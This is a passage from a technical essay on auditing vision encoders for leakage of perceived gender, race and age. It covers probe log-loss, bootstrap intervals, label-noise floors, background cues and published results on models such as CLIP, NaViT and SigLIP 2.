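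Even after the repair, the gender probe's two losses measure its error on each class, not the amount of information within each group. Everyone in the women's group has the label "female", so there is no uncertainty for the embedding to remove. A probe that gave "female" a probability of 0.99 for every image would have a loss of 0.01 on women but 4.61 on men. The two losses should therefore always appear together, and only their average can be compared with the reference loss.

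With balanced training, a higher loss for women means the probe assigns a lower probability to the recorded label in their photographs, or more often predicts a different one. Fewer of these photographs may show clear cues, or annotators may have mislabeled more of them.

The male–female gaps in *Gender Shades* are also differences in error between classes, so they depend on where each company set the threshold between "male" and "female". Face++ misclassified 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men. A threshold more favourable to "female" would have misclassified fewer women and more men. Buolamwini and Gebru criticise the companies for not letting users adjust the threshold. The gap between darker and lighter women is harder to explain this way, because the correct label for both groups is "female" and the same threshold presumably applied to both.

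### How certain is the gap?

A gap measured on a few thousand photographs is partly chance. Resampling the test set, a method called the bootstrap, works for the gap as it does for a single score, except that women and men are drawn separately:

1. Draw as many women as the test set contains, with replacement, and do the same for men.
2. Recompute each group's log-loss, reference loss and gain, then subtract one group's gain from the other's. For a gender probe, subtract the losses.
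3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of bias corrections for early-warning systems, computes its intervals from 5,000 resamples without refitting the parameters, so the intervals don't include the variation from retraining.

If per-image losses have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error of the gap in log-loss on FairFace's 5,162 women and 5,792 men is

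$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{5162}+\frac{1}{5792}} \approx 0.019$$

The 95% interval then extends about 0.04 nats either side of the gap. Two groups can differ detectably even if their separate intervals overlap, so overlap does not show that there is no difference. In this example, a gap of 0.045 nats is distinguishable from zero, but the two groups' intervals would overlap until the gap reached about 0.053 nats.

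### Crossing gender with race and age

*Gender Shades* is a strong argument for looking at combinations of attributes, but the groups soon become very small. FairFace's 126 combinations of gender, race and age average 87 validation images each. With the same standard deviation, the interval for a group of 87 is ±0.21 nats. Crossing gender with race alone is more practical. The smallest of those 14 groups, Middle Eastern women, has 396 images and an interval of about ±0.10 nats.

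Researchers disagree about how small a group can be and still be evaluated. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) evaluates only combined groups with at least 100 samples, which would exclude an average-sized FairFace group. An audit of the image-to-text model PaLI-3 drops groups with fewer than 20. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) warns that dropping small groups, or merging them into an "other" category, can hide harm to the people in them. It instead uses a regression to estimate performance across the groups, and reports reliable estimates even for some with fewer than 25 observations.

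The bootstrap can also be misleading for very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) finds that bootstrap intervals for differences in rates can be too narrow and off-centre. Log-loss is vulnerable to this because a few images can have very large penalties. Suppose one image in 200 has a penalty of 10, which adds 0.05 to the true average. A group of 40 images has an 82% chance of containing no such image, and then no resample can contain one either.

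Resampling each combined group separately at least keeps its size fixed, which helps when a group is small. In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019), bootstrap estimates from small simulated datasets were slightly worse than the plain estimate when one of six groups made up 5% of the data, because some resamples represented that group poorly.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the probe did equally well on all 126 groups, about six would still look unusual at the 95% level. The toolbox *meval* (2025) selects the most "interesting" groups to display by combining the size of each disparity with its statistical significance. This is a sensible way to find problems, but a report that uses it should also state how many groups were tested. The most extreme groups should be checked on new images, because their scores are probably partly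 due to luck.

### Greater exposure or poorer service

If race is easier to read from women's embeddings, women are more exposed to anyone who wants to infer race without permission. The same kind of gap also means that a product that needs the attribute works less well for the group with the smaller gain.

For example, some shops and websites check age by letting customers through if software estimates they are 25 or over, and asking everyone else for further proof. In Hanaoka and colleagues' August 2025 results, one algorithm from the company Yoti estimated that 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 in immigration-office photographs were 25 or older, compared with 0.8% of boys, so the check protects girls less well. As with the overall score, which group is worse off depends on what the embeddings are used for.

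### People outside the two groups

A split into women and men leaves out anyone without one of those labels, such as everyone labelled "young" in MIAP. Non-binary people may be missing from the results or counted under whichever gender an annotator perceived. Transgender people may be counted in a group that doesn't match their identity.

Asking people for their gender does not solve the problem if the analysis still uses only two groups. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022) uses pictures from videos whose participants could identify as male, female or "other". It finds the most similar face in UTKFace for each picture and checks whether the genders match. UTKFace has only male and female labels, so nobody who chose "other" could have had a correct match. The study's breakdown by gender and skin tone also includes only women and men.

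If a dataset has a third gender group, a study can report that group's race and age scores with an interval, even if the interval is wide. *Fairness Theatre* reports an interval for 42 people of unknown gender in its test set. The uncorrected system correctly flagged 67% of the positive cases among them, with an interval from 44% to 88%.

### PaLI-3's comparison of women and men

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models*, also compare averages of negative log-probabilities between women and men, but they measure something different from leakage. PaLI-3 takes an image and some text as input and writes text in response. They gave it CelebA portraits with an occupation such as "plumber" as a prefix and recorded the log-perplexity of the text it generated. Log-perplexity is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each successive piece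 of text:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\text{image},\text{prefix})$$

The formula resembles log-loss, but the model predicts words, not the person's gender. The gender labels are used only afterwards, to sort the portraits into two groups.

For most occupations, log-perplexity was higher for women, by an average of 0.37. With natural logarithms, perplexity was about 1.45 times as high for women. Chen and colleagues looked for occupations more than two standard deviations from this average and found two, "bodybuilder" and "plumber", which the model linked strongly to men. Because they measured from 0.37 instead of zero, an occupation could fall within two standard deviations even if its text was clearly less probable for women.

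This is a measure of association bias, the extent to which a model links a label such as an occupation more strongly to one group. A model could have no gap in log-perplexity even if a probe could predict gender perfectly from its image embeddings, as long as the model's text did not depend on gender. A gap shows that the model responds to a difference between the two sets of portraits, such as clothing or background, but it doesn't measure how accurately a probe could predict gender. A difference of 0.37 between women and men in PaLI-3's log-perplexity therefore can't be compared with a difference of 0.37 in a probe's log-loss.

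## What published probes have found

The best-known studies each cover part of this measurement. Radford and colleagues trained probes for gender, race and age on CLIP's features, but only on FairFace. Dehghani and colleagues used FairFace and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested gender recognition on FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP, but without training a probe. None of these studies trained probes on all three of those datasets and compared their log-losses for women and men, so anyone who needs those figures for a particular encoder will probably have to compute them. The published work gives a rough idea of how well a linear probe can predict these attributes, and includes a few well-controlled comparisons.

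### CLIP on FairFace

In 2021, Radford and colleagues fitted logistic regression to CLIP's features for FairFace images. They compared it with zero-shot CLIP, with a linear probe on a network pretrained on Instagram photographs, and with the classifier that Kärkkäinen and Joo had trained on FairFace itself. They reported accuracy separately for White faces and for the other six race categories combined:

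| Model | Race, White | Race, non-White | Gender, White | Gender, non-White | Age, White | Age, non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probe | 93.4% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 97.7% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 58.3% | 91.3% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 57.1% | 54.3% |
| Instagram network, linear probe | 90.8% | 87.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| FairFace's own classifier | 93.7% | 75.4% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 59.7% | 60.7% |

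The race columns for CLIP cover only two categories, White and non-White. A probe can do well at this and still confuse Latino with Middle Eastern faces, so 93% is weak evidence of accuracy on FairFace's seven categories. The 75.4% for FairFace's own classifier probably comes from a harder task, since it is close to the figure Kärkkäinen and Joo report for four race categories. The easier task therefore probably explains at least some of CLIP's 17-point lead in that column.

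Gender is a fairer comparison because every model had the same two classes. The probe on CLIP misclassified the gender of 3.5% of White faces and 2.3% of the others, while FairFace's classifier misclassified 5.8% and 5.6%. A simple probe on a frozen, general-purpose encoder made about half as many mistakes as a network trained specifically on these labels. The probe on the Instagram network made slightly more mistakes than FairFace's classifier.

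Age accuracy was much lower, at 63%, but the probe had to choose among nine age groups. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so placing a 30-year-old in "20–29" counts the same as placing them in "more than 70". The figure therefore doesn't show whether the probe's predictions were usually close to the correct age group.

These accuracies can't be converted into the probes' log-losses, but they do give a minimum for how much information the embeddings contain. Suppose an attacker sees only the gender probe's guesses and knows that 97.5% of them are correct, which is roughly CLIP's overall rate. Giving each guess a probability of 0.975 results in a log-loss of

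$$-0.975\ln 0.975 - 0.025\ln 0.025 = 0.117$$

The reference loss for FairFace's gender shares is 0.691 nats, so CLIP's features contain at least 0.57 nats of information about perceived gender, or 83% of the uncertainty. The probe's probabilities might give a higher estimate, since some guesses are presumably more likely to be right than others.

The result for race is weaker than its accuracy suggests. About 19% of FairFace's images are labelled White, so always answering "non-White" would be right 81% of the time. The accuracies in the table imply that CLIP's probe matches FairFace's label for 75% of the faces it classifies as White and 98% of those it classifies as non-White. An attacker who used those two rates as probabilities would have a log-loss of 0.20 against a reference loss of 0.49, a gain of 0.29 nats, or 60%. The same calculation for zero-shot CLIP gives a gain of 0.10 nats.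 Both gains are small compared with the 1.93 nats of uncertainty about FairFace's seven race categories, most of which a White/non-White test does not measure.

Radford and colleagues also split the gender results by race. The linear probe's accuracies were:

| Perceived gender | Black | White | Indian | Latino | Middle Eastern | Southeast Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 96.9% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
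| Women | 97.9% | 96.7% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 98.5% | 97.3% |

The probe classified gender correctly for 97.9% of Black women, while Krishnan and colleagues' networks averaged 75% on the same group. It was more accurate for women than for men in five of the seven race categories. The largest gap was among Latino faces, where it misclassified 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women.

Middle Eastern faces show a gap in the other direction, as one would expect if the probe had learned that most faces in that category are male. This evidence is weak, though, because a 2.8% error rate among the 396 Middle Eastern women in FairFace's validation set is about 11 images.

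This table shows how well a probe predicts gender within each race. It doesn't show whether race or age is easier to predict from women's embeddings than from men's. Answering that would require splitting the race and age probes' scores by gender.

### NaViT and the shape of the picture

Most vision transformers resize every picture to the same square, which distorts any that aren't square. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues introduced NaViT, which accepts pictures of different sizes and shapes. They trained linear probes on the frozen features of NaViT-L/16 and ViT-L/16, a standard transformer, using the labels in FairFace and CelebA. They resized the pictures to the area of a 224 by 224 square, so both encoders processed the same number of patches.

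The probes were more accurate on NaViT's features. Dehghani and colleagues compared the paired accuracies with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether they mostly go in one direction. The p-value was 3 × 10⁻⁴, so a result this one-sided would be very unlikely if neither encoder had a consistent advantage. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the advantage, and the paper gives the accuracies only in charts.

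The significance test for NaViT's features does not isolate gender, race and age. With *n* pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, so a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁴ requires at least 13 pairs. FairFace has only three attributes, so the test must pool many comparisons, probably including CelebA labels such as high cheekbones. The result is good evidence that NaViT's features support more accurate labelling of faces in general, but weaker evidence about any one sensitive attribute.

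NaViT's advantage on FairFace more likely comes from the amount of training. Image shape can't explain it, because FairFace images are already square. Dehghani and colleagues usually compare models trained with equal compute, which lets NaViT-L/16 see about five times as many training images as ViT-L/16. They consider this the main reason it performs better overall. The probe result therefore compares two complete training recipes.

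The other NaViT experiment better isolates the effect of a picture's proportions. The researchers cropped pictures at random, keeping at least half the area, which produced rectangles of various proportions. They then gave NaViT the crops either squeezed into squares or in their own proportions, with the same total area. Probes were more accurate when the crops kept their proportions (p = 0.02). Squeezing pictures can therefore slightly lower the measured leakage, so an audit should resize pictures exactly as the product does.

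### Gender recognition after balancing the training data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked whether making CLIP-style models less biased also makes them worse at recognising gender. They trained models on three versions of a dataset of a billion image-text pairs from the web. The first was the original data. The second left out about 10% of the examples so that men and women were equally common and gender had no correlation with occupation. The third also removed gender's correlation with related things, such as computers and briefcases. They used two model sizes, with embeddings of 384 and 768 numbers, and trained each configuration with three random seeds.

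The models then classified each image in FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP as "man" or "woman". The three versions did not differ significantly in their errors (p > 0.05), even though balancing had weakened the models' association of occupations with one gender. This tests zero-shot accuracy, so it doesn't directly measure what a trained probe could read.

There is a useful link between the two, however. Let *z* be an image embedding, and let the two *t* vectors be the text embeddings of the labels, all scaled to length 1. The model predicts "woman" when

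$$z\cdot(t_{\text{woman}} - t_{\text{man}}) > 0$$

Zero-shot classification uses a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled photographs. The most accurate linear classifier on the same embeddings must do at least as well, because it could use those weights. Balancing the training data evidently did not hide gender, since an attacker with enough labelled pictures could at least match the balanced models' zero-shot accuracy.

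It is less certain whether balancing changed the amount of leakage. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that the versions are equal. Zero-shot errors also depend on the text embeddings, so balancing could have changed what the image embeddings contain without changing those errors much.

### Matching faces to UTKFace

*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* reports the closest test to a gender probe on UTKFace. The test compares face crops from 2,982 videos with UTKFace's 24,108 images, and the score is the share of nearest matches with the same gender.

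This probe uses k-nearest neighbours with *k* = 1, trained on UTKFace and tested on pictures from another source. Using separate sources avoids the risk of the same photograph appearing in both sets, and it resembles the situation of an attacker who has to use whatever labelled faces are available. But a single neighbour doesn't give a useful probability for calculating log-loss. As with other k-NN probes, a low score would also be weak evidence that an encoder's embeddings don't reveal gender.

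### Evidence on newer encoders

Evidence on more recent encoders often comes from work with a different aim. Shkabrii and colleagues test a method for fairer classification on frozen CLIP and DINOv2 features of CelebA portraits, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Krug and Stober's FairFace probes date from 2025 but test older networks.

*SigLIP 2* (2025), which introduces a newer family of CLIP-style encoders from Google, reports representation bias for many model sizes. This is the tendency to favour one gender when a picture gives no evidence of gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measure it by giving a model about 8,000 general photographs and comparing the average probabilities of "man" and "woman". The score doesn't measure how well a model recognises gender, because a perfect zero could come from a model that can't recognise it at all and always outputs 50:50, or from one that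 recognises it perfectly in portraits and outputs 50:50 for pictures of cars.

*SigLIP 2* reports that representation bias in the L/16 model with 256-pixel inputs fell to 7.3, from 35.5 in the original SigLIP, and attributes the drop to training on de-biased data. This does not show that leakage also fell fivefold, since Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' balanced models had less representation bias but no significant change in how well they recognised men and women.

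### The results side by side

| Study | Encoder | Dataset | Attribute | Probe | Metric and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues | CLIP | FairFace | White or non-White | Logistic regression | Accuracy: 93.4% for White faces, 92.8% for others |
| Radford and colleagues | CLIP | FairFace | Gender | Logistic regression | Accuracy: 96.5% for White faces, 97.7% for others |
| Radford and colleagues | CLIP | FairFace | Age | Logistic regression | Accuracy: 63.8% for White faces, 63.1% for others |
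| Radford and colleagues | Instagram network | FairFace | Gender | Linear | Accuracy: 93.2% for White faces, 93.9% for others |
| Dehghani and colleagues | NaViT-L/16 and ViT-L/16 | FairFace, CelebA | Labels supplied with each dataset | Linear | Accuracy: NaViT higher, p = 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Dehghani and colleagues | NaViT, original proportions and squares | FairFace, CelebA | Labels supplied with each dataset | Linear | Accuracy: original proportions higher, p = 0.02 |
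| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | CLIP-style models, original and balanced data | FairFace, UTKFace, MIAP | Gender | None (zero-shot) | Errors: no significant difference, p > 0.05 |
| *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* | Several pretrained encoders | Video faces matched to UTKFace | Gender | One nearest neighbour | Share of matches with the same gender |
| Krug and Stober | Three object-recognition networks | FairFace | 126 combinations of race, age and gender | Linear | Accuracy: best on middle layers, poor on the final one |

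Comparisons are safest within a single study. The gender and age probes on CLIP and the Instagram network used the same images and labels, so it is reasonable to conclude that gender and age were easier to read from CLIP's features. The reason is harder to establish because the two encoders differ in architecture, training data and objective.

Comparing rows from different studies is much riskier, even when the dataset has the same name. Dehghani and colleagues describe FairFace's images as 448 by 448 pixels, while Shkabrii and colleagues give their native size as 224 by 224. The two teams probably used different crops, and studies of race may also use different numbers of categories.

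The labelled pictures used for training also affect accuracy. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested two classifiers of the same kind, one trained on FairFace and one on UTKFace, on photographs from outside both datasets. The FairFace classifier was right about race for 81.5% of faces on average, and the UTKFace classifier for 67.4%. These were full networks rather than probes on a frozen encoder, but a probe also learns from labelled examples, so a 14-point difference between two published probes could come from their training pictures rather than their encoders.

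Face-recognition encoders normally expect a tightly cropped, aligned face, so a poor score on FairFace's wide crops or on MIAP might only reflect unsuitable input.

### Does a larger model leak more?

Larger models probably make gender, race and age easier to read, because they generally make visual details easier to read. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* suggests that model size helps an encoder extract the salient information in a picture. But the studies in the table don't isolate the effect of size while measuring all three attributes. Larger models also usually have wider embeddings and often more training, and either can change a probe's score.

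It is unwise to infer leakage from related measures such as representation bias. In *SigLIP 2*, representation bias falls from 19.4 in the B/16 model to 7.3 in the larger L/16, both with 256-pixel inputs, and stays at about that level in still larger models. In the original SigLIP, it barely changes between the same two sizes, from 35.6 to 35.5. The effect of size therefore depended on the training recipe. The same could be true of leakage, which could also rise as representation bias falls, because a model that is better at recognising people may also be better at noticing when a picture contains no evidence of gender.

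### Does the training objective matter?

Some encoders are trained to write captions rather than match them to images. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023), Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues trained encoders both ways on the same web images, which makes their comparison much cleaner than one between CLIP and the Instagram network. Their main probe experiments did not use gender, race or age labels, but the results give reason for caution in experiments that do.

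On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, a linear probe reached 84.2% accuracy with the large matching-trained encoder and 83.0% with the captioning-trained one. When the probe also learned how to combine the patch vectors instead of averaging them, the scores were nearly equal, at 85.9% and 85.8%. On a harder set of photographs, the matching-trained encoder led by 59.1% to 41.6% with linear probes and by 57.4% to 54.5% with probes that learned the combination. Tschannen and colleagues suggest that training to match captions encourages a layout that linear classifiers can use, whereas a captioning decoder can pick information out of individual patches.

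An auditor could easily see the same pattern with gender. A captioning-trained encoder might appear to leak less under a linear probe, but the difference could disappear when the probe can read the patch vectors. Which result matters depends on whether the product stores only the averaged vector or passes all the patch vectors to another model.

*LocCa* (2024) trains an encoder to caption whole pictures, and also to describe particular regions and predict where they are. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 84.5%, almost the same as the 84.4% of an ordinary captioning encoder and the 84.7% of one trained to match images with captions. But when a new decoder used each frozen encoder to find the person or object that a phrase described, it succeeded 88.3% of the time with *LocCa*'s encoder, 64.2% with the captioning encoder and 58.3% with the matching encoder.

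Two encoders with nearly identical ImageNet scores can differ greatly in how easily a decoder can find a particular person in a scene, so general accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. This difference could matter for MIAP, where a photograph often shows several people, although the decoder in this experiment read all the patch vectors, not a single embedding. Encoders like these, which share their training images and differ mainly in their objective, would be good candidates for a direct test with gender, race and age labels.

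## How labels and photographs distort the score

A leakage score depends on the labels and photographs as well as on the encoder. An encoder can have a higher log-loss for women than for men because annotators mislabelled more of the women, or because the women in the photographs stood further from the camera.

### What a correct prediction means

A gender probe's score measures how well it predicts annotators' labels. According to MIAP's documentation, which *Data Cards* (2022) includes as an example, nobody can label gender identity from an image, and some labels will differ from the gender people would give for themselves. A low log-loss therefore means that annotators' impressions of gender can be predicted well from the embedding.

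Those impressions often match what people say about themselves. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a classifier on FairFace's perceived labels, and Jaiswal and colleagues ran it on the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers recorded their own gender. The classifier's output matched the recorded gender for 97.3% of them. However, everyone in that database has the same pose, lighting and clothing, and the only two labels are male and female. An average over 1,441 pictures could also be this high even if mismatches were frequent among transgender people, who make up a small share of most samples.

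Critics object to automatic gender classification itself as well as to its errors. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes research by Scheuerman and colleagues, who found that such classification can conflict with people's own sense of their gender and that this could cause dysphoria. It also describes Giggle, an app that used face recognition to decide whether someone was a woman before letting her in. An audit that reports "gender" where it means "perceived gender" supports the idea that a face is enough to determine someone's gender, even though the audit makes no decisions about individuals. Meister and colleagues concede that even their own research classifier gives the two-gender scheme some legitimacy.

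Age has a true value, but the age labels in FairFace and UTKFace are estimates from appearance. If the algorithm behind UTKFace's labels consistently overestimated the ages of people with grey hair, and the human checker didn't correct the error, a probe could learn the same error and get a lower log-loss by repeating it.

### Race categories that don't match

*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) argues that racial categories mix geography with appearance and define neither. Its example is the label "Indian", which could mean people from India or from the whole subcontinent. People from north-east India may look East Asian to an annotator, so a label based on geography can conflict with one based on appearance. The usual categories also merge hundreds of ethnic groups and have no place for people of mixed race.

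Khan and Fu tested how far face datasets agree on race labels. They trained the same kind of network on each of four datasets, including FairFace and BFW, using the labels Black, White, Asian and Indian. The network trained on BFW matched the labels of 90.3% of BFW's own validation faces but only 64.1% of FairFace's. The FairFace network's accuracy fell less, from 85.7% on its own validation faces to an average of 81.0% on the other three datasets.

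The drop could occur because the datasets contain different faces. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a network on each third. On average, networks from the same dataset agreed more than networks from different datasets did, despite having much less training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the annotators of different datasets applied different rules. This is reasonable evidence, but the thirds of a dataset also share its sources and picture quality, which could explain some of the agreement.

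Agreement also varied by category. Khan and Fu measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over the datasets, it was 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. They then collected sets of 27 to 49 faces from eight ethnic groups. The networks agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less on Ethiopians (0.58), Filipinos (0.47) and Baloch people (0.35). Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets include only a narrow, stereotypical range of Black and Asian faces. If so, a race probe could have a low loss for Black faces because the dataset lacks a wider range of them, and the same encoder might reveal much less about an Ethiopian.

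People also disagree about race. When Girrbach and colleagues had two annotators label 648 images, their agreement on race had a kappa of 0.654. If the seven categories were equally common, the annotators would have given the same answer for about 70% of the images. They disagreed most about White, Latino and Middle Eastern people, and about East and Southeast Asians. For gender, the annotators and the automatic classifier never confused male with female, and differed only over images that one of them considered unclear or mixed.

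### The case for perceived labels

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that race is several variables, including the identity a person claims, the box they tick on a form and the race others take them to be. Each suits different questions. Self-identification suits studies of voting or social networks, for example, while race judged on sight suits studies of racial profiling and discrimination in public places, because a shop guard who follows Black customers around is reacting to how they look.

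This is a good answer to the objection that perceived labels are simply wrong. If the worry is that a system will treat people differently because of how they look, a label based on appearance is the relevant one, and replacing it with self-reported identity could hide some of the discrimination. But Hanna and colleagues also criticise fairness research for treating race as a fixed trait, and point out that observed race depends on who is observing. Online workers may therefore see race differently from the guard.

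FairFace's labels are less useful when the concern is privacy. Someone may want to keep their ancestry private precisely because strangers do not guess it. Each label is a stranger's guess, so the labels cannot show whether an embedding reveals that ancestry.

### The floor set by wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes put a lower limit on the log-loss. Suppose an embedding shows with certainty which of two labels is correct, but a fraction ε of the recorded labels are flipped at random. The best a probe can do is give the correct label a probability of 1 − ε, so its expected loss is

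$$L_{\min} = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\ln\varepsilon$$

With 5% of labels flipped, the lowest expected loss is 0.199 nats, even for a probe that can identify every true label. If the two classes are equally common, the gain can't exceed 0.495 nats, or 71% of the reference loss. For *K* classes with the wrong labels spread evenly over the others, the minimum loss rises by ε ln(*K* − 1), where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With FairFace's seven race categories and 10% of labels wrong, the minimum would be 0.50 nats. If every mistake instead swapped a category with one particular neighbour, such as East Asian with Southeast Asian, it would be 0.33 nats.

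Unequal error rates create a gap between groups. Imagine a two-class age score split by perceived gender, with wrong labels for 2% of the men and 8% of the women. The floors are then

$$L_{\min,\text{men}} = 0.098 \qquad L_{\min,\text{women}} = 0.279$$

The embedding does not cause the gap of 0.181, because everyone's correct age class can be read from it perfectly. Bootstrapping would not remove the gap, because resampling the same images keeps the same wrong labels. A similar gap would appear even if the probe did not adjust its confidence to each group. If it gave every correct age class a probability of 0.95, its loss would be 0.110 for men and 0.287 for women.

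Real labelling error rates vary between datasets. On FACET, a fairness benchmark, Girrbach and colleagues found that several models disagreed with the human gender labels for 10% to 13% of people. After looking at examples, they attributed this to a labelling error rate of about 10%, which would mean a floor of about 0.33 if the errors were random. FairFace's gender labels must be cleaner, because the probe on CLIP's features matched about 97.5% of them. No probe can predict random flips, so random errors can hardly exceed 2.5%.

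Systematic mistakes have the opposite effect, so a low log-loss doesn't prove that the labels are right. If annotators always labelled women with very short hair "male", a probe could learn that rule and its log-loss could approach zero, even though the probe would misclassify all of those women.

Relabelling a random sample gives an estimate of the floor. A second panel labels the images by the same procedure without seeing the first labels. If both panels make independent mistakes at the same rate, the share of images on which they disagree is

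$$d = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

A disagreement rate of 9.5% implies an error rate of 5%. The sample should include enough people from each group to estimate each group's rate separately. In the example above, relabelling 500 men and 500 women would produce about 20 and 74 disagreements, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Relabelling does not reveal mistakes that both panels make, so it helps to recruit the second panel from a different country.

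### Cues outside the person

To find out how much of the information about gender lies outside the person, Meister and colleagues trained networks to predict gender labels from altered versions of two photograph collections, COCO and Open Images, taking the labels for the latter from MIAP. They trained and tested a separate network on each version. These were some of the AUCs, where 50% is chance:

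| What the classifier could see | COCO | Open Images with MIAP labels |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% | 81.2% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| Only the size and position of that rectangle | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| The picture's average red, green and blue values | 58.0% | 59.1% |

When Meister and colleagues blacked out the background in COCO and left the person visible, the AUC for predicting gender fell only from 93.4% to 92.7%, so the background added very little. They conclude that gender prediction is close to incoherent, since a model may be predicting the gender of whoever is most likely to be holding an umbrella, but that seems too strong for pictures in which the person is easy to see. The background probably matters more in MIAP, where many people are small or partly hidden.

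The same experiment works with a frozen encoder and MIAP's one-person images. One copy of each picture has a plain rectangle over the person's box, and another keeps the box and covers everything else. An auditor embeds both copies and the original, then trains and tests a separate probe on each set. The gain with the person covered shows how much the surroundings reveal. Subtracting it from the full gain doesn't give the person's share, because the person and the surroundings may reveal the same thing. The cover should be a rectangle, since one that follows the body leaves its silhouette visible. In COCO, a body-shaped cover gave an AUC of 79.6%, compared with 70.8% for the rectangle. Even a rectangle shows how large the person appears, so a probe given only the box's coordinates is a useful baseline.

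Another test is to apply the probe trained on the original pictures to the covered ones. A sharp rise in log-loss suggests that the probe relies on what was covered, but it may also mean that the encoder handles large blank rectangles badly.

### Bias scores that move with the background

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) asked in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* whether such cues distort measurements of gender bias in four benchmarks: MIAP, FACET, PHASE and a version of COCO with gender labels. They first balanced the numbers of women and men, then trained classifiers to predict gender from one kind of cue at a time. In MIAP, accuracy was 73.3% from a list of detected objects, 58.3% from the background, 57.5% from colour and 51.7% from lighting.

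They then altered the pictures slightly by shifting the hue, changing the brightness, blacking out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurring the background, and confirmed with human viewers that the changes did not affect gender recognition. For models that answer questions, the bias score was the difference in how often the model answered "Yes" for pictures of men and pictures of women, on questions such as whether the person is selfish. For CLIP-style models, it measured how far the 1,000 pictures retrieved for a prompt such as "A photo of a doctor" departed from equal numbers of women and men.

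On MIAP, blacking out 10% of the objects changed one question-answering model's score by 49%, and the weakest background blur changed another's by 88%. CLIP-style models were steadier. Their scores changed by 3% to 18% in the same object test and by 5% to 22% with the blur. Changing the lighting, the cue least related to gender, had little effect. The alterations also changed the models' ranking. On FACET, masking objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

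The percentages exaggerate some of the changes because they are relative to the original score. A bias score that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has changed by 100%, though both values are small. Hirota and colleagues excluded scores below 0.005 for this reason, but this removes only the most extreme cases. The changes in ranking are harder to dismiss, since people often use these benchmarks to choose the less biased model.

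Hirota and colleagues tested bias scores, so the claim that leakage scores would be similarly unstable is an inference. Their object classifier supports part of it. Its accuracy of 73.3% on balanced classes implies a gain of at least 0.11 nats, so an encoder that recorded only which objects were in a MIAP picture would still appear to leak gender. Some of those objects are clothes, such as skirts, which belong to the person rather than the surroundings. The background alone gives a much smaller minimum gain of about 0.01 nats. Leakage scores for clearly visible people are probably steadier than bias scores, because Meister and colleagues' result changed little without the background. An auditor can check this by blurring the backgrounds of the test pictures and recomputing the log-loss with the same probe.

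### Picture quality

Small or blurred faces are harder for both annotators and encoders, and they may be more common in some groups than others. In COCO's training pictures, women take up 18% of the image on average and men 13%, and Meister and colleagues found the same pattern in Open Images. A race or age probe could therefore do better on women simply because women appear larger in the frame.

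There are two ways to test whether picture quality explains a gap between groups. The first compares women and men whose boxes cover a similar share of the picture. The second shrinks clear pictures to several sizes and embeds each version, which changes the resolution without changing the people. Girrbach and colleagues did this with 1,286 crops of people, reducing the shorter side to between 5 and 70 pixels, to find where automatic gender labels stopped matching human ones. If the gap disappears at equal sizes, picture quality is the likely cause.

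Some cues remain at low resolution. When Meister and colleagues reduced Open Images pictures to 7 by 7 pixels, their network still had an AUC of 63.9%. Colour is probably responsible, since on greyscale COCO pictures the network was already close to chance at 28 by 28 pixels.

### The age mix of UTKFace

UTKFace's wide age range affects the gender score because children's gender is harder to judge. When Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their FairFace-trained classifier on photographs from other sources, it was right about gender for 83% of children under 10, 94% of people aged 10 to 29, and at least 97% of those 30 or older. If accuracy were 83% for children and 97% for everyone else, raising the share of children from 5% to 20% would increase the error rate from 3.7% to 5.8% with the same encoder.

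To compare UTKFace with FairFace, an auditor can compute the gender loss within each age group, then average the groups using the same weights for both datasets. Results for children are also worth reporting separately, because a score that depends on toddlers is of little use to a service that stores pictures of adults.

### Pictures the encoder has already seen

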